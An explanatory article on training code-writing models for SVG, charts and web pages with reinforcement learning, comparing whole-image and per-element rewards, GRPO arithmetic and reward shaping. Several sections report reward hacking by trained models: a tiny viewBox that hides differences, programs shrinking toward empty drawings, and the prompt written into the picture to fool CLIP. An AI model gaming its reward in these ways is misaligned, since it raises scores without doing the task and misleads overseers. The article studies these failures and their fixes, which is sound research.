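# Per-element and whole-image rewards in reinforcement learning for models that write code for images, charts and web pages

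## How models are trained to write code that draws, and what a denser reward means

Some language models write code that produces pictures. A user supplies an image or a written description, the model writes code, and a renderer, such as a web browser, runs the code to produce the image or page. The advantage of code over a finished grid of pixels is that a person can open it and recolour one shape, move one label, or enlarge the drawing without blur.

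Developers usually train a model to write drawing code in two stages. The model first imitates existing programs. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. The usual score is a single number for the finished picture. Newer methods score individual shapes, drawing commands or stages of work, in the hope that more detailed feedback will speed up learning. Whether it does, and whether the extra scores give the model new ways to cheat, depends a good deal on what the feedback consists of.

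### Programs that draw

Four kinds of code come up most often. SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) is a text format that lists shapes with their positions and colours. TikZ does a similar job inside LaTeX, the typesetting system used in mathematics and much of science. Plotting code is an ordinary program, often in Python, that calls a library to turn numbers into axes, bars and labels. HTML describes a web page, which may also have to respond to clicks.

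A short SVG program looks like this:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <rect width="100" height="100" fill="lightblue"/>
  <circle cx="75" cy="25" r="12" fill="gold"/>
  <rect x="20" y="50" width="40" height="35" fill="brown"/>
  <text x="28" y="96" font-size="10">Home</text>
</svg>
```

The canvas is 100 units wide and 100 high. It shows a blue sky, a gold sun at the upper right, a brown house and the word "Home". Each of these is an element, a part of the output that a program can draw or remove separately. SVG paints elements in the order they are listed, so the sky has to come first. If it came last, it would hide everything else.

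### Why imitation falls short

The imitation stage, supervised fine-tuning, shows the model a picture with a reference program and raises the probability of each next token of that program. (A token is a fragment of text, such as a word or a few digits; the model emits one at a time.) But many programs draw the same picture. The house could also be `<path d="M20 50H60V85H20Z" fill="brown"/>`, and the sun and the house could swap places in the list, without a visible change. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation* that imitation can penalise a program that is visually accurate but differs from the reference. A model that favours the path version incurs a large loss even though it draws the house perfectly. The loss is small when the model is unsure only about the first digit of `cx="75"`, though writing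 2 instead of 7 would put the sun on the wrong side of the sky.

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe another problem with supervised fine-tuning. The model learns only to continue code that is correct so far, and training never uses renderings of the model's own output. When the model later generates a complicated image on its own, it has to continue from its own early mistakes, and it can loop or invent shapes.

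Neural networks learn from gradients, which give the direction in which each internal weight should move to reduce an error. DiffVG can pass the error between two pictures back through the drawing step when the shapes' coordinates are continuous numbers, because a small change in the sun's position makes a small change in the pixels. But a language model produces a number such as "75" by randomly sampling discrete tokens, and no gradient passes through that sampling. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that DiffVG cannot be applied directly to such models.

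Reinforcement learning avoids the need to pass gradients through the renderer. It requires only a score for each finished program and the probability the model assigned to each token it produced. The score can therefore depend only on the rendered image. For example, *Back2Struct* (2026), which converts images of diagrams into SVG, computes its visual reward from pixels, so the formatting of the code does not affect that reward.

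### GRPO: one number for every token in a program

Training begins by sampling several complete programs, called rollouts, for the same prompt. The renderer draws them, and a scoring function gives each one a score. A whole-image reward is a score computed from the finished rendering and applied to the entire program. Rodriguez and colleagues trained their SVG models with this kind of reward.

The scores then have to become changes in the model. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. It compares each rollout with the others in its group:

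$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Here $R_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, $G$ is the group size, and $A_i$ is the advantage, which sets how much training raises or lowers the probability of a token.

Take four programs with rewards 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their mean is 0.5, so the deviations are −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. The squared deviations add up to 0.2; dividing by four and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.224. Dividing each deviation by this gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. (*Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) also divides by $G$ when computing the standard deviation; dividing by $G-1$ would put the advantages slightly closer to zero.) Rodriguez and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation, so their advantages would be −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. If all four rewards are equal,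 every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

Every token of a program receives the program's advantage. *DRACO* (2026) explains that the advantage multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability, so a positive advantage makes the token more likely in its context and a negative one less likely. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states as a theorem that, with a reward only at the end and no discounting, the advantage is the same at every position. GRPO therefore ranks rollouts against each other but does not distinguish among the tokens within a rollout.

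Some invented scores for the sky–sun–house picture show how badly this can go in a single group. Suppose someone grades each element from 0 to 1 and averages the grades:

| Rollout | Sky | Sun | House | Label | Average | Advantage of every token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −1.34 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.45 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
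| D | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.34 |

Rollout D contains `cx="25"`, which puts the sun on the wrong side. Everything else in it is right, so training makes the misplaced sun more likely. Rollout A has a good sun but nothing else of use, so training makes that sun less likely.

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which parts of an output raised or lowered its score. GRPO eventually solves it by averaging. Over thousands of groups, programs with the sun in the right place score slightly better than otherwise similar programs, and the errors in individual groups cancel out. A single score per program can therefore teach a model where to put the sun, but it may take many more programs than denser feedback would. The case for denser feedback is mainly that it reduces noise and speeds up learning.

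*DeepSeekMath* calls the scheme above "outcome supervision": an outcome reward scores the finished result. The paper also describes an alternative, "process supervision", in which a separate model gives each reasoning step its own score, called a process reward. The method normalises these process rewards across the whole group, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. In a drawing, a step might be one element or one drawing command.

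### Three things called dense

Researchers apply the word "dense" to arrangements that reach the tokens in quite different ways. Rollout D serves to tell them apart.

Component scores are grades for parts or aspects of the output that are combined into one number for the whole program. In the table, grades of 1, 0.2, 1 and 1 average to 0.8, GRPO turns 0.8 into 1.34, and every token, including the sun's, receives 1.34. *RULER* (2026) trains SVG models in this way. A judge model (a language or vision-language model used to score outputs) grades six rubric items separately, and the weighted average of those grades is the reward for the whole program.

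Such scores can improve the ranking of rollouts considerably. *Chart2SVG* (2026) warns that a small geometric error in a mark, tick or label changes a chart's data while the picture stays roughly similar. *VFIG* (2026), which converts complex figures to SVG, notes that a wrong arrow or a misplaced label covers so little area that pixel similarity can remain high. A separate grade for arrows or labels includes the error in the total score but still does not show the model where the error is.

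Local rewards apply to the particular tokens, lines, elements or steps they concern. The sun in rollout D, for example, is compared with the suns in the other three rollouts. D's sun is graded 0.2 and the others 0.8, so the GRPO formula gives D's sun an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others 0.58. Training then makes D's misplaced sun less likely, although D is the best program, and makes the good sun in A, the worst program, more likely. Local rewards can also be built in ways other than comparing rollouts. Kaduri and colleagues, for example, use the change in visual similarity after each drawing command.

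A redistributed advantage takes the ordinary whole-program advantage and spreads it unequally over the code. Suppose the four lines of rollout D have the same number of tokens, and there is some sign that the sun contributed little to the score. Multipliers of 1.2, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.2 average to one, so the advantages become 1.61, 0.54, 1.61 and 1.61, and their average is still 1.34. *ARCA* (2026) explains that keeping the total fixed separates the effect of moving credit from the effect of making the update larger. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the idea to web pages, favouring code that ran during successful clicks and other actions.

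Redistribution multipliers are normally zero or positive, so they cannot make a bad element less likely when its program beat the group average. The sun in rollout D, for example, still gets an upward push, only a weaker one. In *MemCalib* (2026), a method for language-model agents with memory, the multipliers lie between 0 and 4. A local reward can make a bad element less likely, but it also adds to the objective, which raises the risk that the model learns a different task.

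### Potential-based shaping

Suppose a model earns a reward of 0.3 for each new line of SVG that brings the picture closer to the target, with no penalty for lines that make it worse. If the target shows a house, the model could keep earning reward by repeatedly drawing the house and covering it with a blue rectangle. Reinforcement learning researchers encountered loops like this long before language models. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known cases to extra rewards that lacked a particular form.

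The form is a difference. Choose a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number measuring how promising each state $s$ is. For a program under construction, the state is the code written so far. The extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. Text generation commonly uses $\gamma = 1$.

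Over a rollout with states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$, the discounted extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once, in the next term, with a minus sign, so these cancel and only the first and last potentials remain. With $\gamma = 1$, covering the house now subtracts exactly as much reward as redrawing it adds, so the loop gives no net reward.

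The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for every rollout of a prompt, so it cannot change which behaviour is best, but the final potential can, because different behaviour leads to different final states. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small example. One action ends the episode with reward 100 in a state of potential 10, and another ends it with reward 0 in a state of potential 1,000. After shaping, the first action has a return of $100 + 10\gamma$ and the second $1000\gamma$, so the second has the higher return for any $\gamma$ above 10/99. Setting $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ at whatever state ends the rollout keeps the best policy the same with shaping as without it.

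Suppose the potential in rollout D is the similarity between the partial drawing and the target, and that it is 0 on the empty canvas, 0.5 after the sky, 0.4 after the misplaced sun and 0.7 after the house. The label ends the program, so the potential after it is set to 0. With $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards are 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.7, which sum to zero. Adding the whole-image reward of 0.8 to the last step changes the sequence to 0.5, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. The total equals the original reward of 0.8, but it is now divided among the steps, with a negative reward for the misplaced sun. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) uses the same arithmetic for conversations. The potential is zero at the start and end, and the final turn receives the outcome reward minus the credit already given to earlier turns.

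A potential that does not return to zero is sometimes harmless. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, spread a final score over the tokens in proportion to the attention that the scoring network gave each one. They use the 1999 theorem to prove that the best policy stays the same. Their potential rises to the full score at the end, which violates Grześ's condition, but the conclusion still holds because the added rewards sum to the original score, and doubling every program's score does not change their order. This argument fails if the reward contains other terms. If the reward also includes a penalty for long code, adding the final similarity a second time gives similarity more weight relative to brevity.

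The theorem concerns the best policy for a given total reward. It does not guarantee that a particular algorithm will find that policy, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation can cause trouble. Dividing the four rewards in the worked group by a hundred, to 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.008, leaves their advantages unchanged. So if every program in a group fails and the rewards differ only because of a tiny shaping term, GRPO produces advantages as large as if the rewards had differed widely.

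In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) gave language-model agents a small extra reward, in difference form, for predicting their next observation. All eleven runs that combined this reward with the usual normalisation collapsed. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero. Cutting the reward's coefficient tenfold did not help, because the division in the normalisation cancels the coefficient. Removing only that division brought success back to the level of ordinary GRPO. The 1999 guarantee did not strictly apply to these experiments, because the potential scored the agent's own predictions and so depended on the policy. A potential that compares a partial drawing with a fixed target does not depend on the policy, but it goes through the same normalisation if it is included in GRPO's reward.

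### Reward hacking

Wang's agents became predictable and stopped completing tasks. This is reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. In drawing, for example, a program that should depict a home can write the word "Home" in large letters instead. The rubric in *RULER* explicitly penalises such text shortcuts. Potential-based shaping does not prevent reward hacking, because it preserves whatever the original reward favours, including mistakes.

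*RefineSVG* (2026) reports that models in reinforcement learning tend to add redundant SVG elements that lengthen the code without improving the picture. This is not necessarily reward hacking, since a reward based only on the whole image does not change when such elements are added. But a reward for each element could encourage the model to add more of them. The general worry about denser feedback is that each added score can rise without the output improving.

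A dense reward can also harm a model even when it pushes training in roughly the right direction. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a step-level reward a high weight in mathematics training. Accuracy fell from 25% to 12%, even though the part of the reward's update that whole-solution scores could not have supplied stayed closely aligned with an independent estimate of the direction that improves accuracy. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimising the reward.

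### What a fair test holds fixed

To test whether a denser reward helps, an experiment should compare it with a whole-image reward and keep everything else, including the base model and training data, as similar as possible. Kaduri and colleagues trained their own outcome-only baseline from the same starting model because the existing SVG models trained with outcome rewards were not open source.

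The final reward takes more care. If the dense method grades labels with a text reader and the baseline uses only pixel similarity, the dense method may win because of the text reader. A cleaner baseline would receive the same grades averaged into one number, as in the table above, so that the two methods differ only in how the grades are delivered.

Compute is where comparisons most easily mislead. Singh and colleagues tested a reward that cuts each mathematical solution at five points, samples four continuations from each cut, and credits each segment with the change in the fraction that reach the right answer. Those continuations used up 91% of all generated tokens. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the results depended on what the experiment held equal:

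| Held equal | Dense reward minus ordinary GRPO, in percentage points of accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Number of updates | +1.5 |
| Training time | −7.8 |
| Generated tokens | −14.3 |

Given the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates and training with the dense reward made 50. These figures should not be applied to drawing, where rendering a partial program generates no tokens. A token count would also make a dense method for drawings look more efficient than it is. Training time is a fairer measure because it includes the extra renderings and calls to a judge model.

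The baseline also needs tuning. In the same study, a method for choosing better training problems produced a gain that held up on new random seeds, but ordinary GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of it.

It helps to include a placebo. For local rewards, this could mean shuffling the scores among the lines of each program, which keeps their sizes but destroys their information. In Wang's experiments, agents given meaningless prediction targets averaged 78.8% success, while agents that learned to predict observations through a separate training loss instead of a reward reached 68.6% on one random seed. Without the placebo, the 68.6% looked like evidence that prediction helps.

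## One score for the whole picture: SVG generation

At NeurIPS 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues presented Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF), which trains a model to reproduce an image as SVG code using only a whole-image reward. RLRF greatly improved the drawings, but the model also learned to exploit the reward in three ways.

### The training loop

Rodriguez and colleagues worked with the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general-purpose open model that reads images and text, along with StarVector-1B, which already specialised in SVG. They first fine-tuned the Qwen models on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG programs. Reinforcement learning then used only about 16,000 images, from a pool selected for visual detail and for reference programs of more than 500 tokens.

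Each training step uses 32 images, and the model writes a group of 64 programs for each image. Over 500 steps, it writes about a million programs. Training took three days on 32 H100 graphics processors.

Quality rose steadily as the group grew from 8 programs to 64, with no sign of levelling off. Rodriguez and colleagues attribute this to wider exploration. One would also expect this if a single score assigns credit by averaging, because chance features of individual programs cancel out better in a larger group.

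### What goes into the number

The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. The first compares pixels:

$$R_{\text{pixel}} = \max\Big(-1,\; 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}(x_k - y_k)^2\Big)$$

Here $x_k$ and $y_k$ are matching pixel values in the input image and the rendering, and $N$ is the number of such values. Before the comparison, the method shifts and scales each image to have mean 0 and variance 1, so overall brightness and contrast don't affect the reward. For two such images, the average squared difference equals $2 - 2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between their pixels, so the reward is $2\rho - 1$. A perfect copy gets a reward of 1, a rendering with a correlation of 0.5 gets 0, and an uncorrelated one gets −1.

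A variant applies the same formula to outlines. An edge detector extracts the outlines from both images, and the method thickens and blurs them so that a line in nearly the right place still overlaps its target.

The perceptual term uses DreamSim, which combines three image-recognition networks to estimate how alike two pictures look to a person. The reward is $R_{\text{sim}} = 1 - 2 \times \text{sim}$. Rodriguez and colleagues call "sim" a similarity, but the formula gives the highest reward when "sim" is lowest, so it only makes sense if "sim" is a distance, with 0 for identical pictures. Another version of this term compares outlines.

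The last term concerns the code and ignores the picture:

$$R_{\text{length}} = 1 - \big[\max(0,\; \ell - 0.5)\big]^2$$

Here $\ell$ is the length of the generated program divided by the length of the reference program, both in tokens. If the reference has 1,000 tokens, a program of 1,500 tokens scores 0, one of 1,000 scores 0.75 and one of 500 scores the maximum of 1. The term never falls below −1, however long the program is.

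### Results, and how little the choice of terms mattered

The main test used 500 complicated images that the models had not trained on. Lower error is better.

| Model | Squared error after fine-tuning | After RLRF | Length against the reference after fine-tuning | After RLRF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| StarVector-1B | 4.60 | 3.46 | 800 tokens longer | 127 longer |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.48 | 4.79 | 2,500 longer | 199 shorter |
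| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.60 | 4.01 | 2,800 longer | 248 longer |

GPT-4o, without special training, had an error of 16.92. LIVE, a program that fits shapes to one image at a time by gradient descent, reached 2.22, but it took 20 minutes per image and its code was about 18,000 tokens longer than the reference. Rodriguez and colleagues sample five drawings per image at test time and keep the one with the lowest error, so a typical single drawing would score somewhat worse.

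Fine-tuning had to come before RLRF. When the researchers applied RLRF directly to the 7B model, the error was 14.23, compared with 8.60 for fine-tuning alone. They conclude that a model with too little skill in SVG cannot explore usefully.

Results on unfamiliar kinds of image were more mixed. On emoji, the 7B model's squared error fell from 6.39 to 4.93, but SSIM, a measure of local structure (higher is better), dropped from 82 to 74. On icons, squared error rose from 6.16 to 7.38, although the drawings were closer to their targets on a measure that uses a neural network to compare image content. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that icons are mostly thin black lines on white, so a slight shift causes many pixels to mismatch.

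They also trained the 3B model with different combinations of reward terms. In this table, DINO is the content comparison, and higher scores are better.

| Reward | Squared error | DINO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning only) | 7.48 | 92.6 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 95.85 |
| Pixels, outlines only | 4.60 | 95.60 |
| Both pixel terms | 4.50 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim, outlines only | 4.85 | 96.00 |
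| Both outline terms and length | 4.75 | 96.00 |
| All terms | 4.55 | 96.00 |

The 7.48 in the first row is probably a misprint for 9.48, since this model's other scores match the main results exactly. Even if 7.48 is correct, reinforcement learning with the weakest reward cuts the error by 2.6, while the best and worst rewards differ by only 0.4. The researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its score on the test images, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean very little. Combining reward terms sped up learning, but most of the benefit came from scoring the rendering at all, not from the choice of reward.

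*VectorGym* (2026) later used RLRF to train one model on four tasks together, including editing SVG and converting sketches to SVG. Its version of RLRF divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of that of the group, so a group of nearly identical programs no longer produces large advantages.

### Tiny canvases

An SVG's `viewBox` attribute sets which part of the drawing appears. In early runs, Rodriguez and colleagues also used it to set the resolution of the rendering, and they shrank the input image to match. The model learned to write `viewBox="0 0 1 1"`, which made both images so small that almost every difference between them disappeared, and the reward went up. In the extreme case of one pixel, subtracting each colour channel's mean leaves zero in both images, so any two pictures match.

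The fix was to render every program at the size and proportions of the input image.

Per-element rewards would not have prevented this, because they would have been computed from the same tiny rendering and been just as wrong. They might even have made the problem worse. If the method had traced the high reward to the code responsible, it would have concentrated the reward on the `viewBox` attribute, and the model would have learned the trick sooner.

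### Programs that shrink until training collapses

In other runs the programs kept getting shorter until the output was unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues blame the length term. With a reference of 1,000 tokens, cutting a program from 1,000 tokens to 500 raises that term from 0.75 to 1, regardless of the effect on the picture.

They also write that the reward keeps rising as programs shrink below half the reference length. The published formula doesn't do this, because below 500 tokens the expression inside the maximum is negative and the term stays at 1. Either the training code differed from the formula, or something else made the programs shorter than half the reference length.

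They considered a flat reward of −1 for anything shorter than half the reference, but it proved more stable to give the length term a weight of only 0.1 at the start and raise it gradually. At that initial weight, halving a 1,000-token program raises the reward by 0.025, which is less than the penalty for a small loss of visual accuracy.

Scoring single elements might have helped a little here by protecting the most important shapes, but it would not have corrected how the reward weighed brevity against accuracy. The model would still have earned a higher reward by dropping any shape that added less for accuracy than its tokens lost for brevity.

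*Back2Struct* reports a similar collapse under a different reward, which added together points for rendering successfully, for matching the reference length and for visual similarity. The model settled on short, almost empty drawings. Such programs render reliably, and because diagrams are mostly white, a blank canvas already looks a good deal like the target. The revised reward is

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{program renders}] \times \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\text{sim} - \text{sim}_{\varnothing}}{1 - \text{sim}_{\varnothing}}\right),$$

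where $\text{sim}_{\varnothing}$ is the similarity between a blank canvas and the target. If a blank canvas scores 0.6, a drawing with similarity 0.8 now earns 0.5 and a blank one earns nothing.

The subtraction matters because a program that fails to render scores 0 with or without it. GRPO compares programs only with others for the same image, so subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the differences unchanged. A blank canvas originally scores 0.6, which beats an ambitious program that crashes. The subtraction lowers the blank canvas to 0, so the two tie and writing almost nothing is no longer the safe choice. *Back2Struct* stopped the collapse without a length term or finer credit.

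A reward for visual quality can push in the same direction. *GVR-Coder* (2026), which draws diagrams for documents and meetings, deducts points for each visual defect, and the easiest way to avoid layout errors is to draw less. It therefore adds a second term that compares the number of shapes in the output with the number in the reference.

### The prompt written into the picture

The third hack appeared when Rodriguez and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a text-only model, to draw from written descriptions. They had no target image to compare against, so they scored the drawings with CLIP, a network that measures how well a picture matches a text. Because CLIP also responds to writing inside pictures, the model learned to raise its score by putting the description into a `<text>` element instead of drawing what it described.

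They fix this by stripping out such text before rendering and adding a judge model to the reward. The judge answers yes or no to a question such as whether the drawing resembles the description. CLIP was a weak guide anyway, because simple vector drawings look so unlike the photographs it was trained on. After the SVG model was trained with the judge, a larger model rated its accuracy on photo captions at 3.65 out of 5, up from 2.74. The judge and the rater both belong to the Qwen family, so some of that gain may come from biases they share.

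Finer credit would have been harmful here because the CLIP score itself was at fault. Removing the written prompt from the picture would lower the score more than removing any other element, so a method that credits elements by their effect on the score would have rated the text as the best part. *RULER* also reports reward hacking when CLIP and aesthetic scores serve as rewards for SVG, and uses a checklist instead.

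Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, closed the same loophole more bluntly, by giving a score of zero to any program with a text element. This rule also excludes drawings that need labels, so they removed illustrations of letters and words from their training data.

### Finer parts from a single score

"Symbolic graphics program" is Chen and colleagues' general name for code that draws, and their experiments mainly use SVG. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a text-only model, on about 95,000 captions, half of them describing photographs and half illustrations. Training used no reference programs. The reward was

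$$r = r_{\text{fmt}} \times \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\cos(\mathbf{t}, \mathbf{v}) + 1\right),$$

where $r_{\text{fmt}}$ is 1 if the response has the required format and its code renders, and 0 otherwise. The vectors $\mathbf{t}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ represent the caption and the picture, as encoded by SigLIP, a network similar to CLIP.

Their benchmark, SGP-GenBench, includes 3,200 prompts that ask for particular colours, positions or numbers of objects. Training raised the model's average score on these prompts, as graded by a judge model, from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger open model, scored 57.4, and the best commercial model in the comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning, scored 84.8. The trained model's abilities varied between checkpoints. In a separate series of measurements, its texture score fell from 54.9 to 35.7 within 30 training steps.

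During training, the programs steadily grew longer and used more elements. An early checkpoint built a motorcycle from four parts; by step 900 the model used eight and placed them more accurately. It still relied on the same basic shapes, such as rectangles, circles and paths. It also began to add unrequested details, such as sprinkles on a cake, and labelled some of them "optional" in its comments.

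The reward has no term for individual parts. Presumably a motorcycle made of well-placed pieces tends to look more like a motorcycle, so over many groups such programs more often scored higher than the others. This is good evidence that a single score can teach a model to structure a drawing, at least where better structure makes a visibly better picture. A growing number of elements is weaker evidence of quality, since this reward does not penalize extra code.

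The model's use of colour also depended on which network scored its images. With CLIP as the scorer, it used plain colour names such as `red` and `blue`, and with SigLIP it tended towards muted shades such as `#948E8F`.

Chen and colleagues checked the gains without a similarity score or a judge by writing a program that reads the SVG and tests whether two coloured shapes are arranged as the prompt asked. The pass rate rose from 41.3% to 72.2% after training on a CLIP reward. Some of that improvement may come from better instruction-following, because the instruction-tuned version of the same model reached 58.7% without any training in drawing. The trained model placed shapes correctly to the left or right every time, but it passed only 14% of the cases where the prompt asked for two shapes that did not overlap. Contact between two shapes probably changes the overall match between caption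 and picture very little, so the reward did little to discourage it.

### Redundant elements

*RefineSVG* gives the model a second attempt. The model writes a draft, receives the rendering together with a heat map of the differences from the target, and then writes a corrected version. The reward depends only on that final version:

$$R = 0.3\,e^{-3\,\text{MSE}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{sem}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{eff}}$$

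MSE is the mean squared pixel error, and $R_{\text{sem}}$ is the similarity of image content, which counts as zero below 0.3. The efficiency term $R_{\text{eff}}$ counters the models' tendency to add redundant elements during training. It equals 1 for programs up to one and a half times the reference length, then falls smoothly to 0 at three times that length. Unlike the length term in RLRF, it gives no extra reward for programs shorter than the reference, so it cannot push the model towards empty drawings.

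In the 3B model, the efficiency term cut the typical response from about 1,500 tokens to about 800. Visual quality hardly changed. In shorter test runs, content similarity was 0.854 with the term and 0.850 without it, so much of the extra code evidently did not improve the picture.

With a single score, the code for a circle hidden behind a rectangle gets the same advantage as the code for the rectangle. Over many groups, the updates to the circle's code should roughly cancel, so training wouldn't remove it. Scoring each element by how much the picture changes when it is deleted would help, because the hidden circle would get no credit. A small length penalty would still be needed, because zero credit doesn't discourage the model from drawing the circle.

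The two attempts in *RefineSVG* share an advantage as well. If a careless draft leads to an excellent correction, training reinforces the careless draft.

### Which element earned the score

RLRF produces 2,048 rewards at each training step. If the programs are about as long as their references, those rewards are the training signal for more than a million tokens, or more than 500 tokens per reward. Extra terms for outlines or perceptual similarity can make each reward a better measure of the whole picture, but not of its individual parts.

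Two drawings of an eight-part motorcycle can both score 0.7, one because its front wheel is misplaced and the other because its seat is misshapen. The score doesn't show which part is wrong. Kaduri and colleagues, whose outcome-only baseline uses the pixel reward from RLRF, set out to supply that information.

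## Scoring the components and adding the scores: charts, web pages and open-ended drawings

Scoring parts or aspects of the picture separately and adding up the scores is one way to tell a misplaced wheel from a misshapen seat, and it takes little compute. Every token of a program still gets the same advantage, but the total can rank the programs in a group more accurately.

Charts suit this approach because the training data usually include the program that drew the target chart, so a scorer can look up the correct numbers there instead of estimating them from pixels.

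### Checking a chart against its source code

In *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) first measured how much a model improves from imitation alone by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL-7B on between 200,000 and 2.8 million pairs of charts and Python programs. Scores rose steeply up to 400,000 pairs, rose slowly up to 1.6 million, and stopped rising beyond 2 million. Ma and colleagues attribute this plateau to imitation weighting every token equally. Most of a plotting program is boilerplate such as `plt.plot`, and the data values that determine whether the chart is correct are only a small part of it.

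GRPO also treats every token of a program alike, but the advantages in a group sum to zero, so the upward and downward pushes on boilerplate that every program shares roughly cancel. The remaining push is mostly on tokens that differ between the better and the worse programs. If the reward checks data values, those tokens will often be the data values.

The method, Multimodal Structured Reinforcement Learning (MSRL), has a textual and a visual reward. The textual reward first rewrites the generated program in a standard form, so that different ways of defining the same data count as equal. It then compares five attributes with the reference program:

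| Attribute | Comparison | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data values | Match within 5% | 0.4 |
| Chart type | Exact match | 0.3 |
| Layout | Exact match | 0.1 |
| Titles | Number of edits needed to turn one text into the other | 0.1 |
| Labels | Number of edits needed to turn one text into the other | 0.1 |

Such rules can grade only what they can extract, so Ma and colleagues excluded network graphs and funnel charts and kept only charts whose programs store the data as simple lists or flat dictionaries. These filters cut 130,000 candidates to 45,000.

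For the visual reward, the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B compares the rendering with the target and awards up to 100 points: 20 each for chart type, text, data and style, and 10 each for layout and clarity. This is also a component score, but the judge model reads the components from the picture.

The full reward is a weighted sum of the textual reward, the visual reward and an execution reward, which is 1 if the program runs and 0 otherwise. Having a 72-billion-parameter model grade every rendering is slow, so the first stage of training leaves out the visual reward. That stage uses 22,000 charts and weights the textual reward at 1 and the execution reward at 0.5. The second stage uses up to 11,000 more charts and weights all three rewards at 0.5. The model writes eight programs per chart in both stages.

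The main test was ChartMimic, a benchmark of 600 charts from scientific papers. Its low-level score compares the text, layout, chart type and colours that the two programs produce. For its high-level score, a judge model compares the two pictures.

| Reward | Charts used | Programs that run (%) | Low-level score | High-level score | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (fine-tuning only) | – | 93.2 | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
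| Textual | 22,000 | 97.0 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| Visual | 22,000 | 97.4 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| Textual, then both | 27,500 | 96.5 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 576 |
| Textual, then both | 33,000 | 97.5 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 912 |

Either reward alone raises the model's score about five points or more above the plateau. Using both scores barely higher than using the visual reward alone, even with more charts, but takes much less computing time. Differences of a point or two mean little here, because a separate experiment with the same judge and no textual reward gave scores of 77.8 and 81.9 instead of 79.1 and 84.0. Ma and colleagues don't explain the gap.

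The visual reward does not use the code, but it raised the low-level score at least as much as rules that do, which is a little surprising. Colour may be the reason, because it counts towards both the low-level score and the judge's points for style but is not among the five textual attributes.

### Correct parts in an unreadable chart

Suppose the target is a bar chart with ten bars. One program copies every value, title and label correctly but sets the type so large that the labels run into each other and the title covers the tallest bars. Another draws a clean chart in the wrong colours, with one bar at the wrong height. Here is how they might score under the MSRL rules, under the judge's 100-point scheme if the judge marks each item strictly by itself, and with a person who gives one grade for the whole picture:

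| Scorer | Cluttered chart | Clean chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textual reward | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Judge's points, added up | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| One grade for the whole picture | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The clean chart loses a tenth of the 0.4 available for data, and the rules don't score its colours. Under the judge's scheme, the cluttered chart loses the 10 points for clarity, while the clean one loses perhaps 2 for data and 12 for style. The grades in the bottom row are invented, but anyone reading the charts would prefer the clean one.

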